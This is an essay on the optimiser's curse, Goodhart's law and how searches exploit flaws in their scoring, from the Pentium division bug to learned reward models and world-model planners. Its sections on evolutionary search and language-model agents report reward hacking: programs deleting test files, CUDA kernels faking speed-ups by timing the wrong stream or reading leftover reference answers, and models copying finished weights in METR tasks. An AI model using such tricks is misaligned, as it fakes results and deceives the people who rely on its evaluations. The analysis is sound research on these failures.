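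All of this depends on errors being independent of a plan's true worth, the assumption least likely to hold in practice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which plans worth between −1 and 1 are scored with normal errors of variance 4, and all other plans are scored without error. The errors are unbiased and light-tailed for every kind of plan. But a mediocre plan is far more likely to score 10 by luck than a plan is to be truly worth 10, so nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre plans. Kwa and colleagues sampled two learned reward models, which seemed light-tailed, and they suspect that this kind of dependence explains why such models can still be over-optimised.

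Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed for dependence explicitly. If V and E are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, a candidate selected for a very high score U is worth about

U × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as in the earlier example. They assume that values vary more than errors, which keeps the fraction positive. If errors vary more and tend to be highest for the worst plans, it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so value falls by a quarter of a point for every extra point of score, even without heavy tails.

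Gui and colleagues found a similar effect when scoring errors are normally distributed and vary most for bad candidates. As the number of candidates grows, the value of the chosen one approaches that of whichever kind of candidate has the noisiest scores, which can be worse than choosing at random. In four of their six simulations of this case, the value began to fall within 512 candidates. In one of those four, the scores still put about 83 per cent of pairs in the right order.

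Where answers are simply right or wrong, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) has a formula for roughly when this happens. Suppose that right answers score higher on average (μ_r > μ_w) but wrong answers vary more (σ_w > σ_r). The best wrong answer then catches up with the best right one at about

n* = exp((μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²)).

If the average scores differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, n* is about 7. So knowing which answers score higher on average doesn't help much in deciding how far to search.

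### Correcting the scores before choosing

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to estimate each option's true value from its score, then picking the option with the highest estimate. This requires a prior distribution for the true values and a model of how accurate the scores are. In the example with standard normal values and errors, each estimate is half the score. The best of a million options then has an estimated value of 3.4, which matches its true value on average.

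The Bayesian estimates are accurate in a different sense from the unbiased scores they replace. This answers an objection from one reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post about the paper, that the correction just replaces one batch of estimates with another. An unbiased score is right on average over many attempts to score the same plan, while a Bayesian estimate is right on average over all the plans that got a particular score, and the score is what the planner knows when it chooses.

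Halving every score corrects the forecast without changing the choice, but a correction can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Another commenter on the post described ten boxes of coins, each labelled with an estimate. The first estimate, 50, was exact. The other nine could be off by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest was 60. Those nine boxes each contained 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 was the best choice. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction of this kind that reduced bias in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

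The remedy stops the buses from going to the airport road only if the error model allows for faults. A planner that assumes only normal errors halves the score of 999,999,999 to about 500 million and still parks the fleet in a spiral. If its model allows for one fault in a million, the planner infers that such a score must come from a fault, estimates the plan's value at 0, and picks the best ordinary plan. In a search of a million plans, this raises the expected value from 1.3 to 3.4.

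*Goodhart's Curse*, another article on LessWrong, objects that a search over a very wide space will also find any large flaws in the prior or in the estimates of error. This seems to me the most important objection, but it needs numbers to show how much it matters. Suppose that one plan in a thousand belongs to a type whose errors have a standard deviation of 10, but the planner assumes it is 1. A search of a million plans includes about a thousand of these, and the highest-scoring one gets about 33. The planner halves this to about 16 and selects that plan over every ordinary one, although it is actually worth about 0.3.

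Demski and Garrabrant add that exact Bayesian estimates often take too much computation, and are worth trusting only if the prior accounts for the true situation. They doubt that a prior can account for the problems with proposals that a search has optimised to look good under that prior. They think human judgement certainly couldn't be trusted on such proposals, so a machine that judged values exactly as people do would have the same problem.

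The correction still removes the errors that the designers foresaw, and those may be most of them. But the corrected score is also a computed function, and the planner now maximises it. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ therefore applies again, where p is the fraction of plans that the corrected score badly overrates.

### Which kind of Goodhart failure this is

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the same categories to learned reward models.

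The optimiser's curse is *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless when the errors are independent and normally distributed, since more search still finds better plans.

The exploit state W is a case of *extremal* Goodhart, in which selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Sometimes this happens because the measure was a simplification that was only accurate for ordinary cases. W better fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was built for. The planner's scores are exactly right up to 1 and wrong by nearly a billion at W. The city in W need not be extreme in any other way, since a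 traffic jam is fairly ordinary.

In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades without teaching them anything. A planner that rewrote its scoring code would be doing this, but Chantiel's planner doesn't change its code. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. The thought experiment has no such agent, since nobody in it wants the buses on the airport road, but an attacker who knew about the memory chips could add a candidate timetable that triggers the fault. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an outside attacker isn't necessary, because a large enough space of candidates will contain some that themselves carry out adversarial strategies.

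## Whether a search that sees only scores can find flaws in the scoring

The commenter who separated S, H and R had a more serious objection to Chantiel's argument. Optimisation procedures call a function and get numbers back. They don't analyse the hardware that runs the function, and nobody gives them a description of it. On this view, an optimiser that only calls H won't find a weakness in the memory chips. It would find one only if someone built it to do so and gave it the hardware design.

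The commenter also thought that some faults lie outside the space an optimiser searches. Every optimiser is designed for functions whose value depends only on the input, and some also need the function to be continuous or to have slopes to follow. A memory fault can make the value depend on what the machine has been doing as well. The optimiser searches only over inputs, so it can't identify which earlier activity triggers the fault.

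A *score-only search* gets information about its objective only by submitting inputs and reading their scores. It can't look for hardware faults, but it can come across one, because the objective runs on the faulty hardware. If an input triggers the fault, the objective returns a wrong score, and the search treats it like any other score. How likely this is depends on the kind of fault.

### A flaw that a single division reveals

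In 1994, Intel's new Pentium processor turned out to make occasional mistakes in division. An easy way to see one is to calculate

z = x − (x/y) × y.

Moler's *Pentium Floating Point Division Bug* alerted users of the mathematical software MATLAB to an error in calculating z = x − (x/y)y when x = 4,195,835 and y = 3,145,727. Dividing x by y and multiplying by y again should give x, so z should be 0. Earlier Intel chips gave 0, but the flawed Pentiums gave 256 because they calculated x/y as 1.33373907 instead of 1.33382045.

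Suppose that a search treats z as a score to maximise. S is 0 for every pair of numbers, but H is 256 for this one. Submitting the pair therefore reveals the flaw, even if the search doesn't know that the computer contains a Pentium.

The Pentium calculated quotients by long division in base 4. It looked up each digit in a table, using the leading bits of the divisor and the current remainder. The digits ranged from −2 to 2, so a negative digit could correct for an earlier one that was slightly too large. Five entries held 0 instead of 2, and later digits could not correct for that. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from the chip's transistors, seen under a microscope, and counts 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless.

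That examination of the silicon came thirty years after the flaw became public. Intel had found it by testing, and the mathematician Thomas Nicely found it independently while adding up reciprocals of prime numbers. Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, describes how his sums on a Pentium differed from those on an older 486, and how he traced this to a single pair of primes. He had first suspected his own program and then the compiler, which did have a bug. Nicely needed a second source of answers to notice the error, but a search that maximises z can exploit such an error without one, because it selects the highest number whether or not anyone knows that the number is wrong.

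Wrong results can even show how the circuits work. Tim Coe, who designed division hardware at another company, used the Pentium's errors to work out how it must be dividing. In *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, Coe (1994) posted a software model of the divider that explained every error he knew of. According to Moler, in *A Tale of Two Numbers*, Coe predicted the case above without owning a Pentium, then drove to a computer shop to test it. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, compares the flaw to a particle accelerator and the errors to scattered particles, because the errors exposed details of the divider that correct answers would have hidden. A simple optimiser has none of Coe's knowledge of dividers, but a faulty machine's results alone still give it some evidence about the machine.

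The Pentium flaw would rarely do a planner much harm. An error of 256 is about one part in 16,000 of x, and Nicely knew of no single division with a larger relative error. A timetable worth 0.78 might score 0.78005. The error is conspicuous in z only because the formula subtracts the correct part of the answer, leaving the error. A utility function that subtracted large, nearly equal quantities, such as total costs from total benefits, would also make the error large relative to the result.

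### How many calls it takes

Intel estimated that about one pair of operands in 8.77 billion (a fraction of 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰) gives a wrong result. At that rate, a search that draws pairs at random has an even chance of at least one error after about 6 billion divisions, and a 95 per cent chance after 26 billion. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, reported in December 1994 that Intel had run more than a trillion test cases. Coe's post quotes a Pentium owner who tried about 25 billion random arguments and found that just a few went wrong, which is consistent with the three or so expected at Intel's rate.

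Intel also said that a typical spreadsheet user, who does 1,000 independent divisions a day, would get one wrong result in 27,000 years. Pratt put the rate at one error in 75 minutes of continuous division. These figures are compatible. Someone doing ordinary office work will almost never encounter the flaw, but a planner is more like a program that only tries new inputs, and such a program will probably find the flaw within a couple of hours.

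Someone who understood the circuit could find an error in fewer trials. Every divisor at risk starts with one of five bit patterns, which Gwennap lists, and Edelman (1997) gives a proof that six consecutive ones must follow. About one divisor in 200 has this form. Drawing only from these divisors would cut the expected number of trials from 8.77 billion to about 43 million, though a search can succeed without this analysis.

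Intel's rate assumes random operands, but the numbers in real calculations aren't random. IBM estimated a rate of about one in 100 million, which Gwennap considered an extreme upper bound for real work. In a more artificial test, Pratt started with a database containing only the number 1, repeatedly combined numbers from it by randomly chosen arithmetic, and added the results to it. The flaw produced 12 errors in 50 million divisions, about 25 times IBM's rate. Other ways of choosing the numbers give even higher rates.

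| How the numbers arise | Wrong divisions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 in 9 billion | Pratt |
| Random arithmetic starting from 1 | 1 in 4 million | Pratt |
| Divisor very slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | 1 in 200,000 | Coe's estimate, in Gwennap |
| Two whole numbers below 100, each reduced by a millionth | about 1 in 400 | Pratt |

For example, the Pentium calculated 4.999999/14.999999 as 0.333329 instead of 0.33333329. The chip is the same in every row, and only the source of the numbers changes. The fraction of a planner's candidates that are faulty therefore depends on the candidate generator as well as the hardware. A generator that favours round numbers with small adjustments could have an error rate millions of times higher than a test with random inputs would suggest.

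The scores of nearby candidates also affect how quickly a search finds a fault. Suppose a fault occurs at just one setting of 30 switches, so the fraction p of faulty settings is about one in 1.07 billion. If every other setting scores 0, the scores give the search no guidance, and random trials take 1/p attempts on average, or about 1.07 billion. If the score instead rises a little for each switch in the right position, the search can flip one switch at a time, keep the changes that help, and reach the fault within 31 calls, including one to score the starting position.

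In an intermediate case, the score rises only when a whole block of ten switches is right. A search that takes the three blocks in turn then needs about 1,024 random trials for each, or roughly 3,000 in all. The fault is equally rare in each version of the example, so p alone doesn't determine how long a search will take.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, saw the same effect in searches for good solutions. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores the results. One problem asked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch each other. They used a score that varied continuously with the distances between the cylinders instead of counting the ones that touched, and this made the search faster and more successful. For the same reason, a flaw in the scoring should be easier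 to find if its effect grows gradually.

The score doesn't rise gradually as a search approaches the Pentium's faulty pairs, because a pair that narrowly misses the bad table entries still gives the right answer. But the faulty pairs lie close together. Lecture notes from the University of Washington (2005) point out that Nicely's calculation goes wrong for most of the numbers between 824,633,702,418 and 824,633,702,449. A search may need billions of random calls to find the first wrong result, but it can then quickly find more by trying neighbouring numbers, and some of those errors may be larger.

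Chantiel's exploit state, W, is much harder to reach, because a world description that almost causes a memory bit flip scores the same as one that comes nowhere near it. Suppose one description in 10¹⁸ triggers the fault. A planner that scores a million random descriptions a second would need about 30,000 years to find one. Chantiel's loop avoids this problem by going through every possible plan, so it finds every fault that depends only on the input. For a realistic planner, the commenter's conclusion may be right for an isolated fault, but the reason is the number of candidates, not the planner's ignorance of the circuits.

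### Flaws found by evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms are a good test of whether a search that sees only scores can find flaws in the scoring. They score a population of candidates, copy the ones with the highest scores, make random changes to the copies, and repeat. In the usual version, the algorithm calls the scoring code but doesn't examine it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such experiments, including many in which the winning candidate exploited a flaw.

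In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a program to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. A simulator calculated the forces involved, and programs scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft and the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs applied forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero, because a number too large for its place in memory rolls over like an old car's mileage counter.

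The search can't have reached this flaw through gradual improvements in score, since increasing the force would normally make the score worse until the number rolled over. It probably found the flaw quickly because many programs could trigger it. Any controller that braked violently enough had a chance, and a random population is likely to include some that do.

Karl Sims's simulated swimming creatures exploited a flaw where small changes probably raised the score. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, and the errors built up when a body part moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. A slightly faster twitch presumably gave slightly more speed, so selection could improve the exploit gradually.

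Fixing one flaw in the scoring may leave others for the search to find. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested energy model. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but they ended the collaboration after the next search found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law.

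These flaws were in software, while Chantiel was worried about hardware. But the objection should apply equally to both, because the algorithms had no description of the simulators' code either. They called a function and found its flaws, which the commenter had said would not happen. We can't tell from these stories how often it happens. Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking stories from 90 submissions, so there is no count of the searches that ran on flawed simulators without finding a flaw.

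### Faults that depend on what the machine did before

Let H(w, m) be the score of a world w when earlier work has left the machine in state m. The same world can then get different scores at different times. Rowhammer, the memory fault in Chantiel's example, can make the score depend on m in this way. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip regularly renews it. To flip a bit, a program typically has to access a neighbouring row of memory many thousands of times between renewals.

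Ordinary programs almost never do this by accident, because the processor keeps frequently used data in its own fast memory and seldom goes back to the chip for it. An attacker has to bypass that fast memory deliberately, and also needs important data to be stored in the vulnerable row. Chantiel assumed that W would trigger the fault every time. With rowhammer, that would require nearly the same memory layout each time, but the computer may put the same data somewhere else the next time it runs the program.

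Some processors also miscalculate without reporting an error, so the program continues with the wrong number. A defect that factory tests missed, or that develops with age, makes one chip get certain operations wrong, perhaps only when it is hot or only for certain data. Companies that run very large data centres have found such chips in roughly a few of every several thousand machines. If the error recurs whenever that chip processes the same data, a score-only search can find it just as it could find the Pentium flaw, but if the error also depends on temperature or the chip's recent work, it may never recur during the search.

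The objection is strongest for faults like these. If nothing in a plan determines whether the fault occurs, comparing plans can't lead a search towards it. A planner that stores its scores can still choose a plan because of a single faulty score, but that plan would be arbitrary, and scoring it again would almost certainly give an ordinary result.

A search can do more than this if its candidates affect the machine's state, even if the search itself doesn't track that state. In one experiment with GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, the scoring code compared each program's output with the correct output, which it read from text files. After several generations, perfect scores suddenly appeared throughout the population, although the programs clearly didn't work. Lehman and colleagues explain that one program had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave full marks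 when it had nothing to compare. The other programs got perfect scores because the files were already gone from the machine.

An evolutionary algorithm at the University of Freiburg found a similar flaw in the Atari game *Q\*bert*. If a player completes the first level by a particular sequence of moves, the game doesn't advance to the next level and keeps awarding points. The algorithm produced a player that used such a sequence and scored nearly a million points, when the previous record was about 24,000. The developers of one version of the game hadn't known about the bug, even after decades of play. The bug depends on earlier events in the game, but the player's own moves determine those events, so the algorithm could select for players that triggered it.

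Adrian Thompson's experiment shows that physical details of a chip can also influence a search. Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature. When Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, the circuit worked less well, apparently because those parts had been affecting the rest electromagnetically.

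The circuit did distinguish the signals, so this wasn't an exploit, and Lehman and colleagues list it among the unexpected but valid solutions. The result is still evidence against the idea that hardware lies outside the search space. The algorithm chose only how to connect the parts, but each candidate ran on the real chip. Temperature and electromagnetic effects therefore influenced its score, and selection could favour circuits that used them. If Thompson had scored the circuits in an idealised simulation, none could have scored better by using effects that the simulation left out.

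GenProg's candidates are programs and Thompson's were circuits, and both act directly on the machine that tests them. Chantiel's candidates are descriptions of worlds, which affect the machine only through how the scoring code processes them, so they have much less influence on it. The difference would be smaller if the planner simulated each world in detail, because the description would then determine much of what the machine calculated.

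### When a language model proposes the candidates

Many recent searches use a language model in place of random changes. The model reads some of the best candidates so far and writes new ones. It may also see the scoring code or its error messages, and it was probably trained on a lot of similar code. If it recognises a loophole, it can write a candidate that exploits it straight away. The objection assumes that the optimiser gets only scores, so it doesn't apply to a search like this.

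In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to speed up *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Outsiders couldn't confirm this, and Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, reported that a Twitter user had examined the kernels and noticed an exploit. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that a memory flaw in the evaluation code had let some kernels bypass the correctness check.

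Sakana's researchers later wrote a stricter set of tests. Their paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), includes kernels that pass the checks in KernelBench, a public collection of kernel-writing tasks, with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes several common tricks. In one, a kernel does its work on one processing stream while the timer measures another, so the work seems to take almost no time.

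Another trick is a kernel that does nothing. The evaluation code runs a reference solution, which leaves the correct answer in memory, and then reads the kernel's answer from the same place, so a kernel that writes nothing there appears to be correct. Its score depends on what the machine did just before, so by the commenter's reasoning an optimiser shouldn't be able to find it. But the evaluation runs the same steps in the same order every time, so the leftover answer is as reliable as an input. The company Wafer describes a less reliable case, in which a kernel read past the end of its memory and the contents there changed from one run to the next.

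Researchers who use such kernels now have to screen them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (March 2026) compares its results with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, it takes the fastest kernel marked correct in the archive, rejects it if it games the test or only calls existing library functions, and goes on to the next fastest. Checking the fastest kernels first makes sense because a kernel that skips the work will usually be very fast.

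The loopholes AlphaEvolve found are harder to interpret. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which it exploited weaknesses in the verifiers that scored its mathematical constructions. For example, a verifier might check that a function is positive by testing it at many separate points, but the function could still be negative between them. In *math discovery at scale*, one of the mathematicians describes asking for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others, but the verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal. A verifier that ignores differences of less than a millionth, say, would accept any set of points that all lie within a millionth of each other, even if they don't solve the problem.

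It isn't clear how much of this came from the language model. In the mode that the mathematicians used most, the model writes a search program, which then has a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to find the best construction. Such a program may try millions of candidates, and it could find a gap between test points by following the scores alone. But the model could also have written the program to exploit the gap. This makes AlphaEvolve weaker evidence about score-only search than Feldt's aircraft brakes, where the changes were random.

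The problem continues with newer models. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study, analyses thousands of runs in which agents based on three frontier models repeatedly rewrote code to improve a measured result. The researchers also tested the code on held-back tasks, because an agent can raise an easily computed score without getting closer to the real goal, or even while moving further from it.

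A language model may need very little searching to find a flaw in the scoring. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked models to speed up a program that trains another model while keeping the resulting weights (the numbers that training produces) almost the same. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR found that models exploited the scoring in nearly every attempt. An obvious way to do this is to copy the finished weights and skip the training. A search that changes the program at random would take billions of trials to find that loophole, but a model that has read the task can think of it on the first attempt. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that models may also have learned such strategies during training.

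## What search does to learned evaluators and learned world models

An engineer could have repaired the Pentium by filling in five table entries, but a trained neural network has no such entries. Its developers adjust a very large number of internal settings until the outputs are right, on average, for the examples they have. For other kinds of input, the output may be roughly right or more or less arbitrary.

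*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Its reward depends on a terrain classifier that the designer trained on grass and dirt. When the robot encounters lava, the classifier's output is meaningless, so the reward becomes arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in.

The robot met the lava by chance, but a planner can also cause such encounters, because it chooses plans by their scores, whether or not they resemble the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that world models typically learn from recordings of experts, while the planner changes the actions solely to improve the predicted result. The planner often ends up with actions unlike any in the recordings, and the model's predictions for those can be badly wrong.

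Such errors are usually much easier to reach than a rowhammer fault. A network's output tends to change gradually with its input, so a search can follow rising scores into a region where the network is wrong. Many planners also use the network's weights to calculate the gradient of the score, so the objection that an optimiser has only scores to work with doesn't apply to them.

### Two faults that look alike from outside

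A planner scores a plan p as H(M(p)), where M(p) is the world that its model predicts. Let T(p) be the world that would really follow. The difference between the score and the true value has two parts:

H(M(p)) − S(T(p)) = [H(M(p)) − S(M(p))] + [S(M(p)) − S(T(p))].

The first bracket is the evaluator's error on the predicted world. The second is the value lost because the prediction is wrong. The bus planner could fail in either way (the numbers are invented):

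| Plan | Score | Intended value of the predicted world | Intended value of the real result | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send buses over a footbridge that the model treats as a road | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.03 | World model |
| Park the fleet in a spiral | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Evaluator |

Someone who saw only the scores and the results couldn't tell these apart. An experimenter can, by replacing one learned part at a time with a perfect one. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, did this with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, tries 256 random variations of its plan at every step, and gives the most weight to those with the highest scores. Their learned evaluator came from 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. With the hardest search they used, the runner's true return was:

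| | True dynamics | Learned dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 980 | 688 |
| Learned evaluator | 262 | 255 |

The imitation policy got 412 without planning. Planning with the learned world model and a perfect evaluator did better than that, but planning with the learned evaluator did worse, even on a perfect simulator. The learned evaluator therefore caused most of the loss in performance here, though results could well differ on other tasks.

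### Planning through a learned world model

*Trajectory optimisation* is a search for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, tried it on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a network on about half a million steps of the reactor's operation under an existing controller. To raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour, the planner adjusted a 30-hour plan 10,000 times by following the slope of the predicted result. The final plan changed the valves abruptly. When the researchers ran it, the reactor deviated far from the prediction and exceeded its pressure limit.

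The objective here was a hand-written formula for the distance from three target measurements, so H and S were the same function. The search objective R was that function applied to the network's predictions, and all of the error came from those predictions. The planner had no other estimate of the pressure, so it could not have rejected the plan.

Boney and colleagues also planned for HalfCheetah, which has six joints to control. Gradient-based planning failed completely because the proposed actions put the simulator into unstable states. With the same models, a cruder method that samples action sequences and concentrates on the best ones got an average return of about 11,000. Neither method exploited errors in the model when the task was to balance a pole on a cart using a single control. The model was already very good, and the plans stayed close to its training data.

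More recent planners often work from images. A network predicts the features of a future image, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted features are closest to those of a goal image. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tests whether such a planner benefits from a longer search. In one task, an agent has to get through a door in a wall. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted features are closest to the goal's, samples again around those, and repeats. Tian, Wen and Li carried out the planner's current plan after every round.

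The planner solved 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, although the predicted cost of its plans kept falling over the first 30 rounds. After 30 rounds, it failed on 52 per cent of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. In all 61 cases where the two plans could be compared, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan than for the successful one.

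The true cost in this experiment uses the same formula as the predicted cost, but applies it to the image that the agent actually reaches. The evaluator was therefore not the problem, and Tian and colleagues traced the fault to the model's training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The network learned both relationships, so it underestimated by half how far an action would change the agent's position, even though its error on test data was normal. The search therefore chose actions that were too large. After the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, the planner lost only 5 per cent of the problems it had solved.

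The released system could hardly have rejected these plans by looking at its own predictions. The predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones no better than chance. Checks for unusual-looking predictions did little better, because the search had already selected for a predicted ending that looked like the goal. But adding a small network that inferred the actions from the predicted states raised success from 39 to 76 per cent. Bad plans could be detected by the mismatch between the planned actions and the predicted movement, which the original planner did not use.

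Sometimes the real result only stalls. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, followed a planner that guides a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. Its real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps of optimisation and was 23.4 after 90. Meanwhile the model's *optimism*, the real error minus the predicted one, nearly doubled to 16.7. They explain this by writing the predicted cost of actions a as the true cost minus the optimism ε(a). The direction in which the planner changes the actions is then

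−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a).

Each search step lowers the predicted cost partly by lowering the true cost and partly by making the prediction more optimistic. If the true improvements shrink as the plan approaches a real optimum, growing optimism can account for most of the further decrease in predicted cost.

The same model could still judge plans from elsewhere. At 300 points in the maze, Liu and colleagues had it rank eight recorded action sequences, and the correlation between its ranking and the real outcomes was 0.41. For eight plans from its own search, the correlation was −0.03. The model's pick among the recorded sequences still had a higher average real error (30.1) than its pick among the search results (24.3), because nobody had chosen the recorded actions with the goal in mind. The lowest error, 23.0, came from a third source, a candidate generator trained to propose actions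 for a given goal.

*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) provides much weaker evidence. Giving one planning decision 4, 8 or 12 updates led to 9, 8 and 7 successes in 16 trials, respectively. Both lost successes came from the same scene, although in each case the failed plan had a lower predicted cost than the successful one.

### An evaluator that is right 97 per cent of the time

A more accurate evaluator does not always stand up better to search. Bakshi and Bose give a counterexample in which a robot arm has to open a drawer. One of them watched 300 pairs of clips without knowing the true returns and marked the better clip in each pair or answered "can't tell". Excluding the "can't tell" answers, these labels matched the true ranking 97.6 per cent of the time. The evaluator trained on them got 97 per cent of held-out comparisons right, the best of any in the study.

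With the hardest search, the arm opened the drawer in none of 20 runs. The imitation policy that the search started from opened it in 10 out of 10, and so did the same search with the true reward. These plans ran on the true simulator, so errors in a world model can't explain the failures. S was the task's true reward, H was the trained evaluator, and R was H summed over the next 20 steps. The chosen plans would have been rejected under S, but the search didn't use S to choose them.

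The trouble seems to come from the 55 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart. When the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, the arm opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used the true order but left out those 55 pairs, it never did. When they left out 55 random pairs instead, it succeeded in 6 of 10 runs again. Accuracy on clear-cut pairs tests an easier skill than the one a planner needs. A planner has to choose among hundreds of slight variations on one plan, and the close pairs are probably the best guide for that choice.

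Standard tests can therefore overstate or understate how well an evaluator scores a planner's proposals. An evaluator trained on 500 artificial drawer labels got 88 per cent of held-back pairs right, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's proposals. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the evaluator's scores correlated with the true reward at only 0.08 on its labelled data but at 0.66 on the proposals.

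### Choosing the best of n answers

Many language-model systems use a simpler search, best-of-n selection. The model writes n answers to a question, and a *reward model*, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers, scores them. This search has no world model that could be wrong. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) remarks that the method "simply pretends" that the learned reward is the true one. That is, the method sets R = H and treats H as if it were S.

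Measuring the damage requires knowing S for a huge number of answers, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of those pairs. The gold model served as S and a smaller model as H.

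As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell. The researchers fitted it with

G(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about log n − 1 when n is large. The curve starts at 0, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to 0 at d = α/β. This formula was chosen after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

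If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400. It is still 1.16 with 60,000 answers, and it doesn't return to 0 until n reaches about 200 billion. Since d grows only as the square root of log n, drawing more answers past the peak lowers the gold score very slowly. A test that stopped at a few hundred answers would show only improvement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the βd² term mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data generally helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper found no explicit law for how much. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of differences between the gold model and people, so the damage by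 human standards might be greater.

Bakshi and Bose found that the same formula fits their robot planners, and they derived its initial slope. For a search that reweights the candidates gently, the true value improves at first by about

√2 × ρ × σ × d,

where ρ is the correlation between H and S over the candidates and σ is the spread of their true values. If ρ is negative, the search does harm from the first step. HalfCheetah and Hopper gained at first and then lost, with peaks near d = 1, while the drawer task, with 500 artificial labels, got worse from the start.

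*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the *hacking threshold* as the selection strength at which the true reward is highest. Past it, the learned reward and the divergence keep rising while the true reward falls. The paper lists four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

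Khalaf and colleagues' claim that best-of-n can produce only these four patterns, whatever the true reward is, seems too strong. Gui and colleagues proved that the value of the chosen answer, plotted against n, changes direction no more often than average true value plotted against score rank. If that second curve rises and falls only once, the four patterns cover every case. If it changes direction several times, the value of the chosen answer can also change direction more than once, and someone who stopped at the first decline might miss a later improvement.

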